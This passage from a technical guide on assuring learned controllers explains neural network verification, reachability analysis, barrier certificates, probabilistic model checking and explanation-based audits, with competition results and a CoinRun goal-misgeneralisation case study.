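| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Proved |

The first attempt fails because the interval method bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same $x$. An output of 1 would need $x = 1$ in the first ReLU and $x \le 0.5$ in the second. Splitting the range reduces this error. After two splits, the bounds prove the requirement on each of the three pieces, which together cover the whole range.

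Splitting requires many more pieces as the limit approaches the true maximum. For a piece of width $w$ above $x = 0.5$, the upper bound on $y$ is $0.5 + w$. Proving $y \le 0.51$ would therefore take about fifty pieces, and splitting could not prove $y \le 0.5$ with any number of pieces, although it is true.

Better verifiers keep the connection by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$, so

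$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5) \le 1 - 0.5\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is 1, which is inconclusive. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 0.5, which proves the requirement without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically and splits the problem only if the best bound is still too loose. It won the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

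### Exact methods and their cost

An exact method considers the possible states of the ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is just a linear formula, and standard linear programming can find its highest output. The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations:

- Both are active. Then $x$ is at least 0.5 and $y = 0.5$.
- Only the first is active. Then $y = x$, which is at most 0.5.
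- Neither is active. Then $x = 0$ and $y = 0$.
- Only the second is active. This would need $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$, which is impossible.

The maximum is therefore exactly 0.5.

A satisfiability solver handles these cases as logical alternatives. It receives the network and the unsafe set as constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. A mixed-integer solver represents each ReLU with a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the constraints for $r = \text{ReLU}(z)$ are

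$$r \ge 0, \quad r \ge z, \quad r \le ub, \quad r \le z - l(1 - b)$$

Setting $b = 1$ forces $r = z$, and setting $b = 0$ forces $r = 0$.

A verifier is sound if its answers are always correct, so a reported proof means the property holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the first row of the table shows. An assurance case needs a sound verifier but not necessarily a complete one, because incompleteness only leaves some questions unanswered.

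A complete method may take too long to be practical. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. A better algorithm can often skip most of them, but probably not for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also give fast methods for a large class of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

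One of those problems is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and a ReLU network can encode such a formula. An example is "(a or b) and (not a or b)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The term $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ is zero exactly when the first part is true, and $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ is zero exactly when the second part is. Adding $a - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$, and the same for $b$, penalises any value between 0 and 1. The total is zero only if the inputs make the formula true. If the unsafe set is "total equals zero", finding a counterexample means finding inputs that make the formula true. The same construction works for formulas of any length.

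### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of these methods is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended a linear programming algorithm to handle ReLUs. The solver first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves only the linear part. It then corrects the ReLUs whose values are wrong, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only where correction is not enough (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Katz and colleagues tested it on networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice. They proved, for example, that the advice is always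 "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small errors would not change the advice. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to imitate a large precomputed table of scores for the possible situations, using less memory than the table. This is not deep reinforcement learning, although Marzari and colleagues include the networks among their reinforcement learning benchmarks. The training method makes no difference to a verifier, which uses only the weights. But verification results for these networks are not evidence that a policy trained by trial and error, with no table to imitate, would satisfy similar properties.

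Verification has become much faster since 2017, when the ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. The 2026 competition included 186 of these checks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. They covered four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took less than three seconds on nearly all of them, excluding start-up time. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits, settled only 92.

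Part of the improvement comes from faster computers. Researchers have also had years to practise on these networks, and the competition lets them choose their tool's settings. A team with a new policy may not get answers as quickly on its first attempt.

### Small controllers and camera images

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the competition's main track. The table shows its results on seven sets of networks, with time limits averaged over each set.

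| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit (seconds) | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 900 | 60 of 60 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 210 | 99 of 100 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 123 of 200 |
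| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 of 18 |

This is encouraging for controllers that read a few sensors, because their networks are often small. Astrobee's policy has 128 hidden neurons, less than half the number in an ACAS Xu network. Marzari and colleagues also report tests on small policies for standard tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Methods based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

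Splitting the input range can still be impractical when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for the delivery vehicle's 48 readings gives about 280 trillion. Verifiers can instead split on whether each ReLU is active or inactive. This works well if the input range is narrow enough to fix most ReLUs in one state, but each proof then covers few situations.

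This problem is extreme for policies that use camera images. The main obstacle is defining the set $X$. Nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", so most properties concern one image and tiny changes to it. On the vision transformers, each pixel could change by 1/255 of its range, and the MetaRoom checks allow camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre. For the traffic signs, the verifiers found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties. The number of parameters is a lesser obstacle, since α,β-CROWN settled every check on the largest network in the table but only 62 per cent on the vision transformers, which are among the smallest.

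The taxiing benchmark avoids this by joining an image generator to the controller. The inputs become the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene, and a verifier can cover meaningful ranges of all four. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it does not cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces wet tarmac. The assurance case therefore needs separate evidence that the generator represents what the camera will see.

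### Probabilistic verification

When a full proof would take too long, a team can bound the fraction of $X$ that leads to an unsafe action. The simplest method applies the zero-failure rule to single inputs. If three million random inputs produce no unsafe action, the unsafe fraction is below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. A small network can process that many inputs in seconds. PT-LiRPA, one of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' survey, combines linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning to reach similar conclusions on larger problems.

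The guarantee is weaker than a proof because it holds only with a stated confidence and allows some unsafe inputs to exist. Those inputs may also be more common in operation than in the test. Suppose the forest drone's policy chooses a dangerous action only when a tree is between 0.25 and 0.26 m away. If the test draws distances evenly from 0 to 10 m, this range makes up 0.1 per cent of the inputs. But if the policy tends to keep the drone close to its separation limit, the drone might spend a tenth of its time in that range.

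Related methods map the unsafe inputs instead of only measuring their share. For a collision-avoidance network called VCAS, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map took 6,352 seconds to compute. An approximate method took 12.8 seconds and covered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region, and a probabilistic one took 0.65 seconds and covered 90.5 per cent, with an error of 0.02 per cent. The two faster maps help developers choose where to retrain, but they miss about a tenth of the unsafe region. To list the states a controller must avoid, a team needs a method that overestimates the region.

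### Properties that miss the hazard

A correct proof can still be of little use. For the insulin controller, a team might prove that the dose is zero whenever the glucose reading is below 4 mmol/L. This property is easy to state and worth checking, but it permits a large dose at 7 mmol/L when glucose is already falling, which could be far more dangerous because insulin keeps working for hours. Likewise, proving that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in a dangerous encounter does not show that the turn it recommends will avoid the collision. Checking whether a dose or a turn is safe requires a model of how the patient or the aircraft responds over time.

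Robustness properties have a similar weakness. A policy that always turns left is perfectly robust to sensor noise but unsafe.

The input set can also be wrong. Networks usually receive scaled inputs, so if a team writes a distance in metres where the network expects a number between 0 and 1, the proof covers situations that never occur. A set that is too wide causes false alarms. If $X$ allows each of the delivery vehicle's 48 readings to vary independently, it includes combinations that no real scene could produce, and the verifier may return one as a counterexample. Defining $X$ is harder for policies with memory, because it must also cover the memory's contents. Marzari and colleagues know of no practical way to separate the contents that can occur from those that cannot.

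Planted faults can also test the properties. A bad policy, such as one that always drives forward, should violate each property meant to exclude it.

### Rounding and solver errors

Many verification algorithms treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the deployed computer rounds every result. In the two-ReLU example, the output never exceeds 0.5, so tiny rounding errors can't break the limit of 0.8. If the limit were exactly 0.5, the computer might produce 0.5000001 despite a correct proof. To allow for rounding, the team should prove a stricter property. If tests and analysis show that rounding changes an output by at most 0.001, this means proving $y \le 0.799$ for the limit of 0.8. For the robot that chooses between three scores, the team should count $y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2) - 0.002$ as unsafe, since rounding could shift each of the two compared scores by 0.001.

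The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the unsafe set by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and the judges could count both as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received its points, but the judges did not treat the result as evidence against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently on another system, possibly including the one in the vehicle.

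Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer counted as incorrect, even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect answers, α,β-CROWN had one, and Agate had 955. These totals include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. Invalid counterexamples waste time, but a false proof could put an unsafe controller into service.

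False proofs are hard to detect because the judges normally need a valid counterexample to show that a claimed proof is wrong. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time could have had the same score. Other benchmarks include hard-to-find counterexamples planted by their designers. Before checking its own policy, a team can run its chosen verifier on these benchmarks with the same settings.

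A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it. Some researchers are developing verifiers that produce proofs a simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Until such tools are common, a team can repeat important proofs with a second verifier. One with separate code gives a better check, because two tools that share a library can make the same mistake. Even α,β-CROWN and the competition's deliberately simple tool use the same library to calculate their bounds.

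## Formal checks on the controller and its environment together

A policy can pass a single-step check and still cause an accident. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop ($v^2/2a = 100/10$). A verifier proves that the policy brakes whenever an obstacle is within 8 m. The proof is correct, but a vehicle that starts braking at 8 m hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 8}$, or about 4.5 m/s.

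This policy brakes too late for any action to prevent the collision. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the set of states where this is the case the losing set. Here it contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is less than $v^2/10$. To show that the vehicle stays out of this set, a team has to prove a closed-loop property, which is a statement about the sequence of states that the policy and its environment produce together. The verifier therefore needs a model of how the vehicle moves as well as the network's weights.

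### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in at each later step. For a controller that holds each command until its next update, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) first bounds the actions the network could choose anywhere in the current set, using bound propagation, and then applies the equations of motion to obtain the next set. If neither these sets nor the states reached between updates include an unsafe state, the system cannot fail within the period covered.

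Suppose the team raises the braking threshold to 12 m, which is 2 m more than the stopping distance. The policy checks the distance to the obstacle every half second and coasts if it is more than 12 m. The vehicle starts between 21 and 24 m from the obstacle.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 to 24 | 10 | Coast |
| 0.5 | 16 to 19 | 10 | Coast |
| 1.0 | 11 to 14 | 10 | Brake up to 12 m, coast beyond |
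| 1.5, after braking | 6.6 to 7.6 | 7.5 | Brake |
| 1.5, after coasting | 7 to 9 | 10 | Brake, but too late |

After one second, the set lies on both sides of the threshold, so the program splits it and follows both parts. A vehicle that brakes at this point stops 1 to 2 m short of the obstacle. A vehicle just over 12 m away travels another 5 m before the next check, then hits the obstacle at up to 5.5 m/s. A threshold of 15 m is just enough, because the vehicle then always starts braking at least 10 m from the obstacle.

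A reachability proof normally covers only the steps computed. But if the set of reachable states at one step lies entirely inside the set at the step before, later steps cannot add new states, so the proof holds for all time.

A program can also work backwards from the unsafe states or from the goal. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of backward set, because a disturbance can change where a state leads. Proving safety requires every state that *may* reach the unsafe set under some disturbance, while proving that the system reaches its goal requires states that *must* reach it under every disturbance.

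The combined method runs forwards for most of the period and backwards for the last few steps, then compares the two sets where they meet. For a car model with four state variables, 50 steps and the largest network tested, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds, while the combined method took 793 seconds to check both safety and arrival. For an aircraft model with six variables and 10 steps, however, the combined method took up to twice as long as forward analysis.

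### Why the calculated set grows

The program rounds every set outwards to avoid missing a real state, and the excess can build up. Suppose a drone's policy corrects half of its height error $x$ at each step, so the next error is $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$. The error starts between −1 and 1 m. A program that bounds the correction separately calculates a range of −0.5 to 0.5 m for the correction, and so −1.5 to 1.5 m for the next error. This range is too wide because the program treats the error and the correction as independent, the same problem that interval bounds have on a network. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 58 m either way, although the real error is at most 1 mm.

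Better programs keep most of that connection, and splitting the initial set also helps, but the remaining error tends to grow with each step.

A calculated set that overlaps the unsafe states does not prove that the controller is dangerous. The team can simulate episodes from the suspect states to look for a real failure, or try a more precise method. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can settle every case exactly for a sufficiently general class of systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

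### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate can prove safety without calculating a set for each step. It is a function $B$ that gives every state a number. Let $s' = f(s, \pi(s), w)$ be the next state when the policy $\pi$ acts in state $s$ and the disturbance is $w$. In discrete time, the certificate must satisfy three conditions:

- $B(s) \le 0$ for every initial state.
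- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(s') \le 0$ for every disturbance $w$ in the permitted set.

$B$ starts at or below zero and no step can raise it above zero, so the system stays out of unsafe states at every step, however long it runs. If the system moves continuously, the team must also rule out a violation between steps.

For the braking vehicle, a suitable certificate is the distance needed to stop minus the distance available:

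$$B = \frac{v^2}{10} - d$$

Braking reduces both distances by the same amount, so $B$ does not change. Coasting for half a second reduces only the distance available, so $B$ rises by $0.5v$, which is at most 5 m. With the 15 m threshold, the vehicle coasts only when $B$ is below −5, so $B$ stays negative. This proves the vehicle is safe from any starting state with a speed of at most 10 m/s and enough room to stop. With the 12 m threshold, a vehicle 13 m away and moving at 10 m/s has $B = -3$, and coasting raises it to 2, which breaks the third condition.

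A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system arrives. For the drone's height error, $V = x^2$ works because each step divides $V$ by four. The function can also prove that the drone stays safe, because if every state with $V \le c$ is safe, a drone that starts in one of those states never leaves them.

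Some random disturbances are occasionally too large for any controller to handle safely, and the team then needs a certificate that bounds the probability of failure. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a function called a reach-avoid supermartingale. The function is never negative, is at most 1 in the initial states and is at least $\lambda$ in the unsafe ones. Its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target or the function exceeds $\lambda$.

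A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average has at most a $1/\lambda$ chance of ever reaching $\lambda$. A certificate with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ would therefore be enough for the forest drone's limit of 1 violation in 1,000 flights. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound. They assume that each step's disturbance is an independent draw from a known distribution. Wind gusts that last several seconds break this assumption unless the model includes the wind in its state.

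### Checking a learned certificate

An engineer can write down a certificate for the braking vehicle, but probably not for a drone with twelve state variables and a neural network policy. Developers therefore often train a second network as the certificate. Training penalises it for breaking the conditions at sampled states, so a low training error shows only that the conditions mostly hold at those samples.

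The team must verify the certificate over the whole region it covers, because the proof requires the third condition to hold at every step. Checking more random states is not enough, since a system that passes through a single missed state could go on to fail.

One way to show that the condition holds at every state is to check it on a grid. If every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then a margin of at least $K\tau$ at every grid point guarantees that the condition also holds between them. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a vehicle with two state variables and $10^{24}$ for a drone with twelve.

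A network verifier can instead check the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate as one combined formula. This avoids the grid but faces the same limits on scale as other network checks. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates move the burden of verification without removing it. Žikelić and colleagues mention an earlier method that learns a barrier function without a model of the environment. That method does not verify the function, so it cannot guarantee a probability of safety.

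If the check finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data and try again. If they never find a valid certificate, the controller may still be safe, but they have not proved it.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of failure in a system with random faults, such as a motor that sometimes carries out a command twice. The team divides the system's continuous states into a finite number of cells. For each cell, a program finds the actions the policy could choose, the cells that could come next and the probability of each.

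Let $P_k(c)$ be the highest probability of failure within $k$ steps from cell $c$. It is 1 if the cell contains a failure state. For any other cell, it is 0 when $k = 0$, and otherwise

$$P_k(c) = \max_j \sum_{c'} p_j(c')\,P_{k-1}(c')$$

Here $j$ stands for a part of the cell where the policy always chooses the same action, and $p_j(c')$ is the probability of moving from that part to cell $c'$. The formula uses the worst part because the model does not record where in the cell the system is. If one half of a cell leads to failure with probability 0.2 and the other half is safe, the formula assigns 0.2 to the whole cell. Splitting the cell into those halves would show that one of them is safe.

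MOSAIC is an early method for deep reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) tested it on two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. In these tests, each command had a 20 per cent chance of running twice.

| Task | State variables | Steps covered | Largest finite model (states) | Approximate time |
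|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7 | 225,000 | 50 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 7 | 75,000 | 30 minutes |

The upper bound on the probability of failure was zero for some of the pendulum's starting states and close to zero for large parts of the cart's starting region. Both results cover a very short time. The cart's seven steps last 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the task, which is far too short to show that the policy can keep the pole balanced.

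MOSAIC's bounds are valid because its finite model provably contains all the behaviour of the original model. For any state in a cell and any action, the real next state lies inside the region the finite model gives. The true probability of failure therefore can't exceed the calculated one if the equations of motion and the fault probabilities are correct.

A finite model whose probabilities are estimated from test runs can understate the true risk. Suppose a vehicle passes through a cell 1,000 times in testing without a collision. The model checker will then use an estimated collision probability of zero for that cell. But the true probability could be as high as 0.3 per cent per visit, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a mission with 20 visits would end in a collision about 6 per cent of the time.

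The way cells are defined can also make the model misleading. A cell defined only by distance from an obstacle groups slow vehicles with fast ones, so its estimated transition probabilities depend on how many of each the tests included. A model built this way can help a team find the most likely routes to failure, but an assurance case should present its result as a statistical estimate and include the uncertainty in every transition probability.

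### What current tools can prove

The best recent comparison of closed-loop tools is an annual competition that runs every tool on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools on 12 problems. None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took to prove a selection of the requirements.

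| Problem | State variables | Period covered (s) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 | Not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
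| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

CORA's proof for the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is impressive for a system with twelve state variables, but its scope is limited. The drone always starts level and without rotating, so only its starting position and velocity vary. The model includes no wind, and the requirement concerns only the drone's height. JuliaReach could prove the same requirement only when each starting range was a hundred times narrower.

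Spacecraft docking has a third as many variables but remains unsolved. Its controller was trained with reinforcement learning, unlike several others in the competition. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of states CORA calculates grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, a maximum speed that depends nonlinearly on distance. JuliaReach succeeded with half the original range of starting velocities. Frequent controller updates also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart updates 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA could verify it only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the originals.

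The way a policy is trained can greatly affect how hard it is to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained using sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. A team that intends to prove a closed-loop property should therefore consider verification before training, because it may not be able to verify a policy trained only for reward.

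### A proof for all time

Kresse and colleagues proved that their controllers keep adaptive cruise control safe indefinitely in a system with two state variables, the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed. Each controller divides the possible states into boxes and chooses one action for each box, so the verifier does not have to bound a neural network's output over a range of inputs.

ReachECO also repairs controllers that fail the check. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the program searches for a safer action. If every action it tries fails, it goes back one step and searches for a change there, which the policy that brakes at 8 m would need. It repaired and verified all five cruise controllers in an average of 19 seconds each, or 2 seconds when given the losing set in advance.

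When the losing set was supplied, the repairs changed about 8 per cent of the boxes, while repeatedly retraining the same controllers until they passed changed about 97 per cent. A smaller change makes it easier to decide which tests to repeat, but the repaired controller is still a new policy.

The proof assumes that the car ahead never changes speed. In the competition's version of cruise control, the car ahead does brake, but the proof for that version covers only five seconds. Neither result shows that the vehicle would be safe if the car ahead braked hard after a minute of steady driving.

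ReachECO's reachability analysis also identified a possible violation after three steps in a car controller that had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO changed 39 boxes and verified the result in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the calculated reachable set was too large. All their examples have few state variables, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

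### Turning assumptions into claims

A closed-loop proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions about that system hold. The assurance case should therefore state each assumption as a claim with its own evidence. The table shows what could happen to the vehicle with the 15 m threshold if an assumption were false.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Claim to support | Possible evidence |
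|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model is correct | On a wet road the vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s² and can hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s | The vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or more in all operating conditions | Brake tests with wet roads, worn tyres and full loads |
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | A 10 per cent downhill slope leads to a collision at up to 5.5 m/s | Slopes and winds never exceed the values in the proof | Site surveys, weather records and limits on use |
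| State estimates are correct | A distance reading 1 m too long leads to a collision at up to 3 m/s | Sensor errors stay within the proof's allowance | Comparisons with an independent measurement |
| The system starts inside the initial set | A pedestrian steps out 6 m ahead, and the vehicle hits them at 6 m/s or more | The sensors detect every obstacle while the vehicle can still stop | Detection tests and barriers around the route |

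The evidence for the dynamics model overlaps with the evidence that the simulator is valid. But a proof often uses simpler equations than the simulator, so the team also has to compare those equations with the real machine.

The bounds on disturbances also need scrutiny, because smaller bounds make a proof easier. In the competition's problem of a car driving to a goal, the error in the car's acceleration is at most 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a 1 per cent slope in the road would change the acceleration by about a thousand times that much.

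The result of a formal check can depend on how people are assumed to behave. In one competition problem, a neural network advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verification tool CORA proved that the advice prevents a near collision if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, a near collision occurs. An assurance case that relied on the favourable result would need evidence of how pilots actually respond.

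The proof also assumes how often the controller updates. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation. The team must therefore show that the real controller updates at the rate used in the proof.

A team can sometimes remove an assumption by including the error in the proof. For example, raising the braking threshold to 16 m would allow for distance readings that are up to 1 m too long. For the assumptions that remain, a correct proof means that a violation can occur only if at least one of them fails, so

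$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails})$$

If a proof for the forest drone had four assumptions, and each failed on at most 1 flight in 5,000, the drone would violate its separation limit on at most 0.8 flights in 1,000, which is within the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000. This calculation suits conditions that change between flights, such as wind. A mistake in the equations of motion affects every flight, so the team has to judge how likely such a mistake is. If the team is only 99 per cent confident in the equations, the proof alone cannot justify more than 99 per cent confidence that the drone stays within the permitted rate.

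## Audits based on explanations

Tests and proofs can establish what a policy does in the conditions a team has chosen, but not why. The reason matters once conditions change. Suppose the delivery vehicle trains only on sites where the obstacle stands halfway between the start and the destination. Its policy could learn to steer around whatever the obstacle sensors detect, or it could learn to swerve at a certain distance from the destination. Either policy would pass every test on such sites, and a proof limited to those sites could hold for both. If someone moved the obstacle, only the policy that relies on the obstacle sensors would avoid it.

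An explanation describes which inputs or internal calculations lead to a policy's actions. It can show that a policy behaves well for a reason that will not hold in service. It can also suggest where the policy will fail, so testers know what to try.

### The policy that ran past the coin

A clear example of a policy that succeeded for the wrong reason comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well policies cope with levels they did not train on. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

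In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on game levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The policies still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

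The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward function describes. It differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun reward function was correct, and the policies scored badly on it once the coin was moved.

Ordinary test levels would never have exposed the fault, because the coin was at the far right in all of them. Even a test with moved coins can make a faulty policy look partly successful if it counts only how often the policy collects the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained policy may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

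Langosco and colleagues saw behaviour that fit both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so they made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "move right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so an auditor who examined only the critic would have described the policy's goal wrongly.

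The team also proposes a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It compares two accounts of a recorded episode $\tau$, namely that the policy was pursuing some reward function $R$, or that it was a device $d$ with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low in the new conditions even though $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in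 larger problems, so an auditor of a real controller would have to rely on experiments like the permeable wall.

More varied training can prevent the fault. When the coin was in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the CoinRun policies ran past it much less often. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a policy that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that a policy kept relying on the goal's usual location until the goal's positions in training covered quite a large region. A team therefore can't assume that a little randomisation has removed a wrong goal.

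### Interpretability in an assurance argument

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a GSN pattern whose top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it:

- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that people need, and the explanation is faithful to how the model works.
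- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so that this audience can understand the explanation.

For the insulin controller, a doctor investigating an overdose would need an explanation of one dose soon after the event, while an engineer choosing tests would need a description of the whole policy before release. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* makes the same distinction between explaining accidents afterwards and predicting future behaviour.

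Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. They may notice if the map is wrong, but if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, they cannot see why the second network produced that diagnosis.

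The pattern supports a claim that people can understand a system, which is different from a claim that the system is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) connects these claims for a decision-support system that helps clinicians wean patients off ventilators. Nobody can write a complete specification for such a system, but clinicians can use explanations to check whether its predictions depend on valid clinical factors. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient. Lee and colleagues include "mechanistic" evidence in their classification of evidence for AI safety cases.

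### What each method computes

| Method | What it computes | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution (saliency) | How strongly each input affects the output in one state | The vehicle turns because of the obstacle readings |
| Counterfactual state | The smallest realistic change to a state that changes the action | The vehicle would have gone straight if the obstacle had been further away |
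| Episode summary | A short selection of the moments where the choice of action matters most | Reviewers can predict what the policy does in dangerous situations |
| Surrogate | A simpler model that imitates the policy over many states | The policy approximately follows a stated rule |
| Internal features | Patterns of activity in the network that match objects or events | The network detects obstacles and uses this to choose actions |

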